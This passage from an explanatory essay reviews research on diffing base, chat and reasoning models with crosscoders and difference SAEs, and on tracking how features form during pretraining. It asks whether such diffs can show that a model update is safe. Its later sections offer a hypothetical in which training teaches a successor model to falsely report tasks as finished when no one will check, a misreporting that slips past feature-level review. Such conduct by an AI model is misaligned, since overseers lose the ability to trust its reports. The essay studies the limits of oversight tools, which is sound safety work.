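A latent can be specific to the chat model without affecting what the model writes. To test the effect of a chosen set of latents, Minder and colleagues added the latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations at layer 13 and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared this hybrid's next-token predictions with the real chat model's using KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are identical. The baseline is the divergence with unaltered base activations.

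On 512 conversations, swapping in the chat version of all the latents reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the first nine tokens (the team left out the first token of each response). The two crosscoders did almost equally well, but a reviewer could use length to identify the latents responsible only in the BatchTopK crosscoder. There, the half of the leading latents that looked most exclusive by length reduced the early divergence by 50%, and the other half by only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half that looked most exclusive did no better than the rest, and sometimes worse. Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead identified the useful ones and nearly matched BatchTopK.

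So the L1 crosscoder had found much of the difference, but its lengths were useless for identifying it. This is good evidence for Latent Scaling, because it ranked latents by how well they fit the activations, while the test measured the model's predictions.

### What the dictionary leaves out

The team also tried the opposite swap, keeping the base model's reconstruction and replacing only its reconstruction error with the chat model's. Over full responses, this reduced the divergence slightly more than swapping in the entire dictionary. A follow-up post, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025), puts both reductions at 60%. Over the first nine tokens, swapping the error reduced the divergence much less than swapping the dictionary, so the crosscoder seems to capture how a response begins better than how it continues.

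The two figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of a fixed total. Apparently both parts can restore some of the same behaviour. Even so, the result badly damages premise 2, the claim that everything that matters shows up in the diff. A reviewer reads a diff latent by latent, but the error has no latents. So someone could examine all 73,728 latents, find every one harmless, and still know nothing about the error, which moves the base model as close to the chat model as the whole dictionary does.

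The usual measure of quality, explained variance, does not detect this problem. The BatchTopK crosscoder explained about 88% of the variance in the activations on held-out text, but much of an activation is common to both models, so a dictionary can score well by capturing what did not change.

The test also can't reveal what chat training changed after layer 13. The hybrid uses the chat model's own layers there, so the baseline includes those changes too. Even a dictionary with no error would list only what is new at one layer.

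Dumas and colleagues tried to reduce the error by training a dictionary only on the differences between the models. They subtracted the base model's activation from the chat model's at every token, which cancels out whatever the two models represent identically, and trained an ordinary SAE on the result. This difference SAE closed 88% of the gap in KL divergence, compared with 60% for the crosscoder, and its error closed only 30%. It also found many more chat-specific latents. Using only latents with ν below 0.3 or 0.6, it closed roughly 40% to 60% of the gap, compared with around 10% to 20% for the crosscoder.

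A dictionary with more chat-specific latents has an advantage in that last comparison, so the team repeated it with a difference SAE of just 2,304 latents. That SAE still closed 37% and 55% of the gap at the two cut-offs, and 82% with all its latents. *SAE on activation differences* (2025), a two-week project published on the same day, also found the approach valuable. The difference SAE also beat the crosscoder in Kumar's backdoor experiment, although that crosscoder used an L1 penalty.

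Difference SAEs look like the better choice for a developer picking a tool today for this kind of update. They still don't support premise 2, because an error that closes 30% of the gap is a lot to leave unexamined. Dumas and colleagues also point out that nobody knows the right answer for chat training, which makes it hard to compare methods objectively.

### Old features in new places

Minder and colleagues cannot distinguish a latent that chat training created from an existing latent that now activates on different texts, which they call a significant limitation. This limitation results from the formula for β, and it matters more for a safety argument than the false alarms that BatchTopK fixed.

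Only texts on which a latent is active count towards β_base. In the recipe example, the accurate dictionary had a chat-only latent for the 10 texts on which only the chat model represented a recipe. The base model's activations on those texts contain nothing along the recipe direction, so both ratios are 0, as they would be for a concept that the base model lacks. Even a perfect crosscoder with a perfect test would therefore report this latent as chat-specific, although the base model has the concept and uses it on 90 other texts.

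This is probably not rare. About 60% of the 109 pairs with nearly identical directions were active mainly in different contexts, and some were almost never active together. The team says earlier research suggests that fine-tuning mostly repurposes what a model can already do, but they consider the evidence inconclusive. Difference SAEs don't solve the problem either, because an old feature that activates in a new place also creates a difference between the two models.

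A latent that passes the test therefore supports the narrow claim that the base model was not using this direction on these texts. Steering the base model could help test the stronger meanings of "no counterpart", but Minder and colleagues steered only the chat model.

A failed test can also mislead a reviewer. Suppose a latent for flattery is active on 100 texts. The base model represents flattery just as strongly on 70 of them and not at all on the other 30. Then ν is 0.7, and the team's tally would count the latent as falsely attributed. This is correct in the sense that the concept is old, but the chat model now uses it on 30 texts where the base model did not, and those may be the very texts a reviewer needs to see. Using Latent Scaling to filter out "false" novelty would remove this latent from the list.

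### Two updates with nothing on the list

The problem is clearest in the medical and reasoning models, where the BatchTopK crosscoder found no latents exclusive to the new model even though both updates were meant to add skill. The medical model started from Gemma's chat version and trained on medical material. The reasoning model started from a small Qwen model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek R1, then trained for a long time with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers.

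In the invented figures at the start, "new skill, no new latents" was an impossible result. A real crosscoder can produce it, but it offers little reassurance. Under a looser standard, which requires only a ratio below 0.6 and ignores the lengths of the directions, the BatchTopK crosscoder had 158 candidates in the medical model and 22 in the reasoning model. If reinforcement learning mainly taught the model to use old features for new skills, even a complete list of new features could be empty although the model's behaviour had changed a great deal.

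## Reasoning training

Reasoning training teaches a language model to work through a problem at length before it answers, and it can create very large performance gaps between closely related models. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B solved 27.8% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition math problems, while a version trained on DeepSeek R1's written reasoning solved 79.8%.

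A gain of that size might come from new features, from old features that become active at new times, or from old features that the model connects or orders differently.

The kind of training matters too. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model problems whose answers a program can check, and makes successful attempts more likely. Distillation trains a model to imitate text written by a stronger one, so it could pick up things from its teacher that it would never have produced by itself. Most of the reasoning models discussed here are distilled from R1. The main exception is QwQ-32B, which Alibaba's Qwen team trained with reinforcement learning.

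### An old direction with a new effect

Reasoning models often backtrack, meaning they stop partway through a solution, write "Wait", and try another approach. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the direction behind this behavior in the Llama model distilled from R1 and in its base model.

The reasoning model first wrote solutions to 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the places where it backtracked. The team then ran both models on these same texts and recorded their activations at layer 10. For each model, they averaged the activations shortly before backtracking and subtracted the overall average:

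v = (mean activation before backtracking) − (mean activation overall)

The best results came from positions 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the previous sentence. So the direction reflects something that happens before the model writes "Wait".

To test the two directions, the team added each one to each model's activations and counted how often the model wrote "wait" or "hmm". The base model's direction made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as its own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, which is a close match in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions almost always have a similarity within 0.05 of zero.

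Several controls support the result. Random noise, the average activation, amplified activations, and directions for other reasoning steps all had weaker effects, although noise made "Wait" somewhat more common. The base model's direction did not directly raise the output scores of "wait" or "but", so the reasoning model's later layers must process it in a way that produces backtracking.

Ward and colleagues suspect that the direction represents a more abstract concept, which the two models use differently. If so, the change is in how the later layers respond to it. A crosscoder at layer 10 would probably class this feature as shared, and Latent Scaling would probably give the same result, because the base model represents the feature on the same texts.

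This also complicates the use of steering to check whether a feature is new. A reviewer who steered only the base model would see no backtracking and might conclude that the model lacked the feature, when in fact it had the direction but did not respond to it by backtracking.

The result comes from one pair of models and explains only part of the mechanism. The direction is active across most text, and the reasoning model sometimes backtracks without it. The team suspects that several directions act together, because moderate steering worked but weak steering did not. They measured words rather than correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain on mathematics comes from this direction.

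### Old behaviours at new times

Venhoff and colleagues tested a bolder hypothesis, that the base model can already perform each step of good reasoning and that training mainly teaches it when to do so. They built a hybrid in which the base model writes the solution and the reasoning model chooses when to steer it:

1. Collect about 430,000 sentences of written reasoning and average the activations over each sentence. Train a very small SAE on them, with between 5 and 50 latents, so that each latent stands for a broad type of step, such as checking a result.
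2. For each type, search for a direction that makes the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's next sentence. Find one more direction for what reasoning texts have in common, such as writing in the first person.
3. Let the base model write. At each token, run the reasoning model on the text so far and use the SAE to identify the type of step that should come next. Add the matching direction to the base model's activations.
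4. Try several steering strengths and keep the resulting token that the reasoning model rates as most likely.

The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the hybrid recovers:

(hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning accuracy − base accuracy)

The results on MATH500 from October 2025 varied widely:

| Base model | Reasoning training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
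|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 18% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distillation | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 4% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distillation | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning (QwQ) | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% | 12% |

The same Qwen2.5-32B base model scores 59.4% in one row and 63.4% in another, so differences of a few points mean little. On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, the larger Qwen models already scored above 90%, leaving a gap of only two to four points to recover.

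The hypothesis has some support in the larger models for both kinds of training, since the hybrids recovered more than half of every gap on MATH500. It has little support in the two smaller models, which were both distilled. The results don't show that the hypothesis fits reinforcement learning better than distillation. QwQ has the highest figure on MATH500, but it is the only model in the table trained with reinforcement learning, and on GSM8K Venhoff and colleagues recovered 58% of the small gap for QwQ and 82% of the one for the distilled 32B model.

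Even the 91% needs care, because much of it has nothing to do with choosing the right step at the right time. The team ran three controls on the QwQ pair:

| Steering of Qwen2.5-32B | MATH500 | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 0% |
| General direction only | 76.8% | 58% |
| General direction, plus random directions | 77.2% | 60% |
| General direction, plus learned directions at random times | 77.8% | 63% |
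| General direction, plus learned directions at chosen times | 84.4% | 91% |

The general direction, a constant push towards text that looks like reasoning, closed more than half the gap on its own. The learned directions added 7.6 points when the reasoning model selected between them, and almost nothing when the selection was random. Timing therefore matters, but less than the constant push, accounting for about a third of the gap in the most favourable case. The result still supports the claim that the base model already had much of the ability, because a single direction cannot contain the solutions to hundreds of problems.

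The reasoning model may contribute more than timing, because it also selects among candidate tokens in step 4. The control with random directions is some evidence against this. If that control kept the selection step, selection alone added less than half a point. But random directions may have given the reasoning model few useful tokens to choose from.

The Llama row in the first table is the pair that Ward and colleagues studied. They had found that the reasoning model's backtracking relies on a direction already present in the base model, yet steering the base model recovered only 4% of the 52-point gap. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that steering directions may be less clean in smaller models, so this result doesn't prove that the remaining 96% comes from new features. Still, the evidence that old features explain the gain is weakest for the pair with the largest gain.

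The two studies also seem to disagree about whether steering can make a base model reason differently, probably because they found their directions in different ways. Ward and colleagues derived theirs from activations, while Venhoff and colleagues searched for directions that change what the base model writes. A model can represent a concept along one direction but respond to steering along another, so a reviewer looking for a feature's counterpart has to check both what activates the candidate and how it affects the model's output.

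### Latents that promote or suppress "wait"

A crosscoder can show whether any of the features behind backtracking look new. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders with 32,768 latents on the same Llama pair, at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network.

They wanted to know how much each latent contributes to the probability that the next token is some form of "wait". The direct method is to set one latent's strength fⱼ to zero and see how far that probability M falls:

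mⱼ = M − M(with fⱼ set to 0)

Doing this for every latent would take 32,769 runs on each text. The team instead used the approximation

mⱼ ≈ fⱼ × (dⱼ · ∇M)

where dⱼ is the latent's direction in the reasoning model and ∇M is the gradient, which gives the rate at which M changes as the activations move. Multiplying that rate along dⱼ by the latent's strength estimates its effect, and the gradient is the same for all latents. The team kept the 50 latents that most promoted "wait" and the 50 that most suppressed it.

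Both groups contained many latents shared by the two models. None of the 50 promoters was exclusive to the base model, but some of the suppressors were. More surprisingly, the suppressors included more reasoning-only latents than the promoters did. Training on reasoning seems to have added ways to suppress "wait" as well as ways to produce it.

Some of the reasoning-only latents are probably not new. The team used the L1 penalty, and they advise readers to treat the split with caution because of the errors that Minder and colleagues had found. In a chat-trained version of the same Llama model, half of the latents that the L1 crosscoder classified as exclusive were not exclusive.

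The team suspects that the base-only suppressors exist because the base model never learned to expect "wait" in these texts. If reasoning training removed their influence, part of the change in behaviour came from losing an inhibition. A reviewer who checks only the successor's new features could miss this loss, even though Premise 2 of the diff-based argument covers everything that matters in the change.

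Steering had varied effects. On a problem about prime numbers, one suppressor made the reasoning model return to its first approach, and another made it repeat that it didn't know. Adding a third made it finish with an answer, while subtracting it made the model try again. Adding a promoter often made the model just repeat "wait".

The team also steered with four latents on 100 problems from MATH500, during the first 100 tokens of each solution. The solutions grew by 21% to 45%. Accuracy was 81% without steering, and 84%, 81%, 79% and 61% with the four latents. These latents affect how the model reasons, but the experiment gives no clear evidence that strengthening any one of them makes the model better at mathematics. The team steered only the reasoning model, so the experiment can't show whether the base model could have used the same directions.

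Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, report stronger evidence of change. They trained a crosscoder on Qwen models and found latents for self-correction and checking calculations, among others. The directions for reasoning features differed significantly between the distilled and base models. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ward and colleagues, who found that two clearly different directions, 42 degrees apart, both produced backtracking.

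Reinforcement learning may leave fewer new features than distillation does. Using their better crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found no exclusive latents after further reinforcement learning in a Qwen reasoning model. That fits the high recovery Venhoff and colleagues report for QwQ on MATH500. But the studies used different models and dictionaries, and nobody has compared the two kinds of training under the same conditions.

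### The same parts in a different order

A solution is a sequence of steps, and training may change the sequence without changing the steps. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, looked for changes of this kind. They split each written solution into sentences, recorded the activation at the end of each sentence, and compressed it into a shorter list of numbers, z. They then fitted a model in which the solution is always in one of a few hidden states:

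z(next) = Aₛ z(now) + bₛ + noise

Each state s has its own matrix Aₛ and vector bₛ, which describe how the activations tend to move from one sentence to the next. A table gives the probability of each state following each other state. The states roughly match stages of reasoning, but each one summarises a region of activations, so it is much coarser than a feature.

The order of a model's states can change while the states themselves stay the same. For example, suppose a base model and a reasoning model have the same three states. In the base model, a state continues into the next sentence with probability 0.4 and switches to each of the other two with probability 0.3. In the reasoning model, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1. Each state takes up a third of the sentences in both models, but it lasts 1/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7 sentences on average in the base model and 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 in the reasoning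 model. A reviewer who listed the states and counted how many sentences each took up would find no difference between the models.

Harrasse and colleagues measured the order by comparing each state's probabilities with completely random switching. A score of 0 means that every state is equally likely to come next. The base model in the example scores 0.07 and the reasoning model 0.47. They also calculated the effective number of states, which gives less weight to rarely used ones, and the chance that a state continues. These are the averages over four sets of problems:

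| Pair | Effective states, base → reasoning | Chance of continuing | Distance from random switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen 32B and QwQ | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

The distance from random switching rose in every pair. In the Llama and QwQ pairs, the number of states barely changed, so "the same parts in a different order" describes them well. In the two smaller Qwen pairs, the number of states roughly doubled, which could reflect new kinds of steps as well as a new order.

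The difference might arise only because reasoning models solve more problems. To check, the team used only school problems that both models in a pair had solved, and fitted five states to each model. In the Qwen 14B pair, a state lasted 2.86 sentences on average in the base model and 8.65 in the reasoning model. In the 1.5B pair, the averages were 2.18 and 4.73. When the team shuffled the sentences within each solution, the hidden states predicted the activations worse than a one-state model did, so the fitted states depend on the order of the sentences.

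The controls don't rule out another explanation. Each model was working through its own text, so if a reasoning model writes several sentences where the base model writes one, its states will last longer even if both models go through the same stages. The team could test this by running both models on the same solutions, as Ward and colleagues did, but its four controls don't include that comparison.

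An intervention provides some evidence that the order matters. The team fitted the hidden states to a reasoning model, then periodically nudged that model's base version towards the same pattern of change. The base model did better on hard problems it had consistently failed. As with the hybrid, the help came from the reasoning model, so it may have supplied more than the order.

A crosscoder is badly suited to finding this kind of change because it processes tokens one at a time and doesn't record which latents tend to follow others. Both models also usually read the same text, so the comparison misses cases where the successor would have written a different next sentence. Kassem and colleagues reduce this second problem by including text that each model wrote, but their method still treats each token separately.

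### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The studies of features are relevant to a wider dispute about reinforcement learning. Some researchers argue that it mostly amplifies abilities the base model already has, while others argue that it can create new ones.

The case for amplification rests largely on letting a model try each problem many times. As Harrasse and colleagues summarise the earlier research, models trained with reinforcement learning usually win when each model gets only a few attempts, but base models can sometimes match or beat them when both get a large number. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

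1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Two invented problems show how the ranking can reverse:

| Invented problem | Base, 1 attempt | Trained, 1 attempt | Base, 256 attempts | Trained, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| B | 1% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| Average | 1.5% | 25% | 96% | 50% |

Training made the model much better at problem A, which the base model could already solve occasionally. It also made the model stop trying the approach that had sometimes worked on problem B. On this view, reinforcement learning makes good solutions more frequent but narrows the range of solutions.

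The hybrid experiment fits this account. If steering a base model closes 91% of its gap with QwQ on MATH500, the base model must have had much of the ability already.

New abilities could still account for the remaining 9% of that gap. Success over hundreds of attempts can also overstate what a base model can do, because the model may reach the right numerical answer through bad reasoning. A fairer test would use problems where a checker examines the whole argument.

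Long problems strengthen the case for new abilities. Suppose a solution needs 50 steps in a row, and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.8. It will complete the solution about once in 70,000 attempts (0.8⁵⁰). If training raises the probability for each step to 0.99, the model will succeed about 60% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but it almost never completed all 50. Whether the trained model has a new ability depends partly on how we define the term.

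Harrasse and colleagues argue that rewards for whole solutions would strengthen states that the base model already has. But when they trained Llama on 100,000 of R1's solutions, the effective number of states on MATH500 rose from 2 to 9 in the first quarter of training, and they concluded that the structure was not inherited from pretraining. That run used distillation, so the result may not hold for reinforcement learning.

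For the kinds of mathematics in these studies, amplification explains more of the evidence. But the models have at most 32 billion parameters, and the conclusion may not hold for larger models or much longer training.

Even if reasoning training only amplifies steps the model could already take, going from one success in 70,000 attempts to 60% is a capability gain. Success at harmful plans could rise in the same way. A predecessor that completed such a plan only once in 70,000 attempts would probably pass its tests and build up a good safety record, but that record would be very weak evidence that the successor is safe.

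### When shared features carry the change

If old features explain most of a gain, exclusive latents should become useful again as a warning. The argument at the start depended on a new skill always producing new latents, which made their presence worthless as evidence. Suppose instead that only 20% of harmless reasoning training updates produce new latents that survive careful checks. A new latent would then need an explanation, and a reviewer would have few to examine.

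But this works only if worrying changes still produce new latents. If a skill can arise from shared features, a harmful disposition may be able to do so too. Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. As before, 1% of updates are worrying:

| Share of worrying updates with new latents | Chance that the update is worrying if there are new latents | Chance if there are none |
|---|---|---|
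| 95% | 4.6% | 0.06% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

In the first row, finding no new latents cuts the risk from 1% to 0.06%, which would be strongly reassuring. In the second, the same finding hardly changes the risk. The reviewer sees the same short list in both cases and can't tell from it which row applies.

For example, suppose both models have a feature for "nobody will check this" and another for "report that the task is finished". In the predecessor, the two are unconnected. Training rewards the successor for work that looks complete, and its later layers begin to activate the second feature in response to the first. The successor now claims to have finished tasks when no one will check. Both latents can keep their old directions and a relative decoder norm of 0.5, so neither appears on a list of exclusive latents.

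None of the studies of reasoning looked for a harmful disposition, so they don't show how common this is. The closest evidence is the earlier work on emergent misalignment, where the directions that control the misbehaviour existed before the training that caused it. Ward and colleagues showed that the general mechanism is real. They found a direction in the Llama base model that stayed largely the same while its effect changed.

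Their method could also catch the example above. A reviewer would steer both models with the "nobody will check this" direction and compare their behavior. But the reviewer would have to know which shared features to try. A crosscoder like the one Troitskii and colleagues used has 32,768 latents, most of them shared, and checking every pair for a new connection would mean testing more than 500 million pairs.

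## Features that form during pretraining

It is hard to show that any given feature is new in chat and reasoning training. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, is a clearer case. The network starts with random weights and learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. It can do nothing useful at the start, but by the end it handles grammar and recalls facts, so features for those abilities must form during pretraining.

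Developers save copies of the weights, called snapshots, during pretraining. Snapshots from one run share an architecture, a way of splitting text into tokens and a source of data, so none of these can explain differences between the snapshots. Comparing them is therefore a good way to measure how many new features ordinary learning produces.

### One dictionary for 32 snapshots

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), Ge, Shu and colleagues extended the crosscoder from two models to 32 snapshots of the same model. They used the 160-million- and 6.9-billion-parameter models from Pythia, an open model family with 154 public snapshots per model. Because most change happens early, they used all 20 snapshots from before step 10,000 and only 12 from the remaining 133,000 steps.

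The set-up is the same as for two models, except that each latent i now has 32 decoder directions, with dᵢₜ the one for snapshot t. In simplified form, training minimises

Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λ · Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(fᵢ ‖dᵢₜ‖)

The penalty Ω rises with the size of a latent's contribution and then levels off, so it penalizes a strong contribution only a little more than a moderate one. As when comparing two models, training shrinks a latent's direction towards zero in any snapshot where the latent doesn't help. The lengths ‖dᵢₜ‖ across successive snapshots therefore show when a feature appeared.

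The exact step at which a feature counts as formed depends on the cut-off chosen for the length of its latent's direction. Suppose that length is 0.05 at step 512, 0.4 at step 1,000 and 1.0 at step 2,000. The feature counts as formed at step 1,000 if the cut-off is 0.3, but at step 2,000 if it is 0.5.

To check that length is a fair measure, Ge and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each snapshot's activations to predict when a given latent was active. The classifier's error fell as the latent's direction grew longer, with an average correlation of −0.87. This is good evidence, but the method could still date some features later than they formed. Ω is steepest near zero, so the penalty still shrinks weak contributions and could hide a feature that has only begun to form, much as the L1 penalty hid weak features in Gemma's base model.

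### What forms first

Some latents already existed in the untrained network. They dipped and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Ge and colleagues saw the same turning point in two more Pythia runs with different random starting weights and in a GPT-2 model, so it is probably not specific to one run.

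The model had improved a great deal before then. In the first steps it learned how often each token and each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs, and its loss fell close to the lowest that these statistics alone allow. So even in pretraining, a large improvement can come before most of the new features form.

Simple features tended to form before complex ones. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, latents that respond to the preceding token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction latents, which detect when a pair of tokens is about to repeat and help complete it, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The general trend is weaker than these examples suggest. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 random latents from the smaller model, its ratings correlated at only 0.31 with the step at which each latent peaked.

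To connect latents with abilities, the team used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the model must choose a plural verb despite the singular noun just before it. They used gradients to estimate each latent's effect on the choice, then removed the latents with the largest estimated effects or kept only those. On most tasks, a few tens of latents out of 98,304 were enough to destroy or restore performance, and random latents had far less effect. The exception was a task about working out which of two people receives something, where removing the top latents damaged performance but keeping only those latents did not restore it.

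Latents for plural nouns formed before latents that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". The model kept the ability during training, but the largest contributor to it changed among three of the latents.

The date when an ability first appears in a model's output can also mislead, because the model's activations may support the ability earlier. The model's last step, the readout, compares the final activations with a stored direction for every token in the vocabulary, and training has to learn those directions too. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pythia-1B at training step 1,000 preferred "is" to "are" after the words "The keys to the cabinet". When the finished model's readout was applied to the same activations, "are" scored higher. In small models trained from scratch, raising only the readout's learning rate closed this gap between activations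 and output sooner.

An earlier model can fail a test even though its activations already contain the information it needs. If its successor passes because it is better at reading out that information, a crosscoder on a middle layer may find no new features. A reviewer would then be wrong to conclude that the crosscoder had missed one.

### Measuring which snapshot relies on a latent

A long decoder direction shows that a latent helps to rebuild a snapshot's activations, but the snapshot may not use it for the task in question. *Crosscoding Through Time* measures use directly. Each test prompt has one right and one wrong next token, such as "The octopi" followed by "have" or "has", and gets the score

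m = log p(wrong) − log p(right)

The indirect effect of a latent at snapshot t is the change in this score when its strength is set to zero:

IEₜ = m(latent removed) − m(intact)

A positive value means that the latent was helping the model to choose the right token. The relative indirect effect is each snapshot's share of the total:

RelIEₜ = |IEₜ| / Σₛ |IEₛ|

Here is an invented latent for plural subjects, tested on "The keys to the cabinet":

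| Invented snapshot | p(are), p(is), intact | p(are), p(is), latent removed | Indirect effect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Late | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4 | 1.10 | 0.79 |

In the last row, for instance, the score rises from log(0.2/0.6) = −1.10 to log(0.4/0.4) = 0. The late snapshot accounts for about four fifths of the latent's total effect.

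The team applied this to models with about a billion parameters from three families. In Pythia, accuracy on matching verbs to subjects was about 50% (chance) after 128 million tokens of training and more than 90% after 4 billion. Each step uses roughly 2 million tokens, so this rise occurred between about steps 64 and 2,000, which includes the point where Ge and colleagues saw features begin to form.

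A crosscoder on the snapshots at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens then showed how much each latent mattered at each snapshot. For a latent that detects the word ending "-ists", the shares of its importance at the three snapshots were 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14. For one that detects prepositions, they were 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. In general, the early snapshots relied more on latents for particular tokens, and the late ones relied more on latents for grammatical categories.

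Accuracy on this test hardly changed between 4 and 286 billion tokens, but latents specific to the last snapshot kept appearing. Other abilities presumably improved as the model trained on about 70 times as much text, so the new latents probably reflect learning that the test didn't measure. A single test is therefore a poor guide to how many new latents to expect.

Early snapshots of BLOOM, a multilingual model, often had separate latents for the same grammatical role in different languages, while later snapshots had latents that covered several languages. A latent of the later kind may have no single counterpart in the predecessor, even if the predecessor had a separate latent for each language.

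The relative indirect effect is a fairly reliable measure. When the team removed the leading latents one by one, the results usually agreed better with it than with the relative decoder norm. In one comparison of Pythia at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, the correlation was 0.96 for the indirect effect and 0.69 for the decoder norm. The decoder norm did slightly better in a few comparisons of OLMo, the third model family.

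Relative indirect effect could also reveal old features with new uses, like the backtracking direction in Llama. One sign would be a latent with equal lengths in both snapshots and a share of 0.99 in the later one. But the reviewer needs a task with known right and wrong answers, which is much easier to write for verbs than for concealment. The measure also hides changes of sign because it uses absolute values. If a latent has an effect of −1.1 in the predecessor and +1.1 in the successor, each model gets a share of 0.5, as if nothing had changed.

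### Following a latent from one snapshot to the next

A crosscoder needs memory and computing power in proportion to the number of snapshots. Xu, Huang and colleagues avoid this in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) with a method called SAE-Track. They train an ordinary SAE on the first snapshot, then start each later snapshot's SAE from the previous one. Activations change only a little between neighbouring snapshots, so each later SAE can need less than a twentieth of the usual training steps. Each latent also tends to keep the same index from one SAE to the next.

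In Pythia-410M, latents for single tokens were present from the start and often stayed the same, while latents for broader concepts formed gradually out of noise. The directions of many latents kept rotating after their meanings had settled.

That drift is easier to follow with continuous tracking than by comparing two endpoints. Suppose a direction turns by 10 degrees between each pair of neighbouring snapshots, always the same way. Each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.98, so the directions are easy to match. After nine turns the direction is at right angles to where it began, and a reviewer who compared only the endpoints would call it new. Tracking also reveals features that form and disappear between the endpoints, and narrows down which part of the training produced a feature.

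However, a latent with the same number doesn't always represent the same feature. Some of the latents that Xu and colleagues followed changed meaning partway through training. The model may have reused an old direction, or the dictionary may have reassigned a latent that was no longer needed.

Snapshot crosscoders can make the opposite mistake and split one concept across several latents. Ge and colleagues found three latents that all responded to long repeated passages, each during a different stretch of training. After step 2,000, almost exactly one latent for this concept was active at any snapshot, but the total number grew with the size of the dictionary. Someone who saw only the first and last of the three would report one feature lost and another gained, although the concept had been there throughout. The team says such splits are rare and mostly affect latents that activate often.

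### How much novelty is normal

Ordinary pretraining produces many latents that have no counterparts in earlier snapshots. A developer could use this to estimate a base rate of novelty, meaning the number of new latents to expect when ordinary training produces a given capability gain. The developer would have to use the same dictionary size and checks as for the successor, because both affect the count.

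Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, come closest to such a measurement. They trained separate SAEs on four layers of two Pythia models at seven snapshots. They matched latents between snapshots when their activations on a sample of 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5, and counted an unmatched latent in the later snapshot as a birth. The table gives their counts, with rates per step worked out from them:

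| Births | Steps 0–1,000 | Steps 1,000–10,000 | Steps 10,000–143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, total | 1,288,000 | 154,000 | 91,000 |
| Pythia-160M, per step | 1,288 | 17 | 0.7 |
| Pythia-410M, total | 1,414,000 | 287,000 | 82,000 |
| Pythia-410M, per step | 1,414 | 32 | 0.6 |

These figures are counts of every token on which a new latent was active, not of the latents themselves, so a latent active on 1,000 tokens adds 1,000. Even so, the fall is so steep that a base rate has to come from a comparable stage of training, because a rate taken from the first thousand steps would make almost any later update look normal.

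Matching latents between dictionaries is the weak point of the analysis. Separate dictionaries for the same model often share fewer than half their latents, so some births must be failed matches. Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with other random seeds and a larger training budget, but neither check measures how many births are false. Training two dictionaries on the same snapshot would measure this, because any births counted between them would be false.

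The other counts also warrant caution. The 160M model had 3,327 active latents before any training and 2,408 at the end, so the total doesn't measure the model's ability. In its last layer, the number fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000 while the model's predictions kept improving. By then, replacing that layer's activations with their average did less damage than replacing them with the dictionary's reconstruction.

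New latents are useless as evidence of danger without a base rate, and even a perfect base rate would only help detect dangers that add many latents relative to the normal variation between harmless updates. Suppose that the number of new latents in harmless updates with a given capability gain is normally distributed, with a mean of 210 and a standard deviation of 20. As before, 1% of updates are worrying. If worrying updates add 10 extra latents, they average 220. A count of 230 is then about 1.45 times as probable under a worrying update as under a harmless one, which raises the probability that the update is worrying from 1% to only 1.4%. If worrying updates instead add 100 extra latents, an update with 300 new latents is almost certainly worrying.

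Treating new features from ordinary pretraining as harmless is also an assumption, since none of these studies sorted new latents into harmless and worrying ones. Pretraining text contains lies and manipulation, and a model that predicts such text well may form features for them. The snapshots are harmless partly because the models are small and weak.

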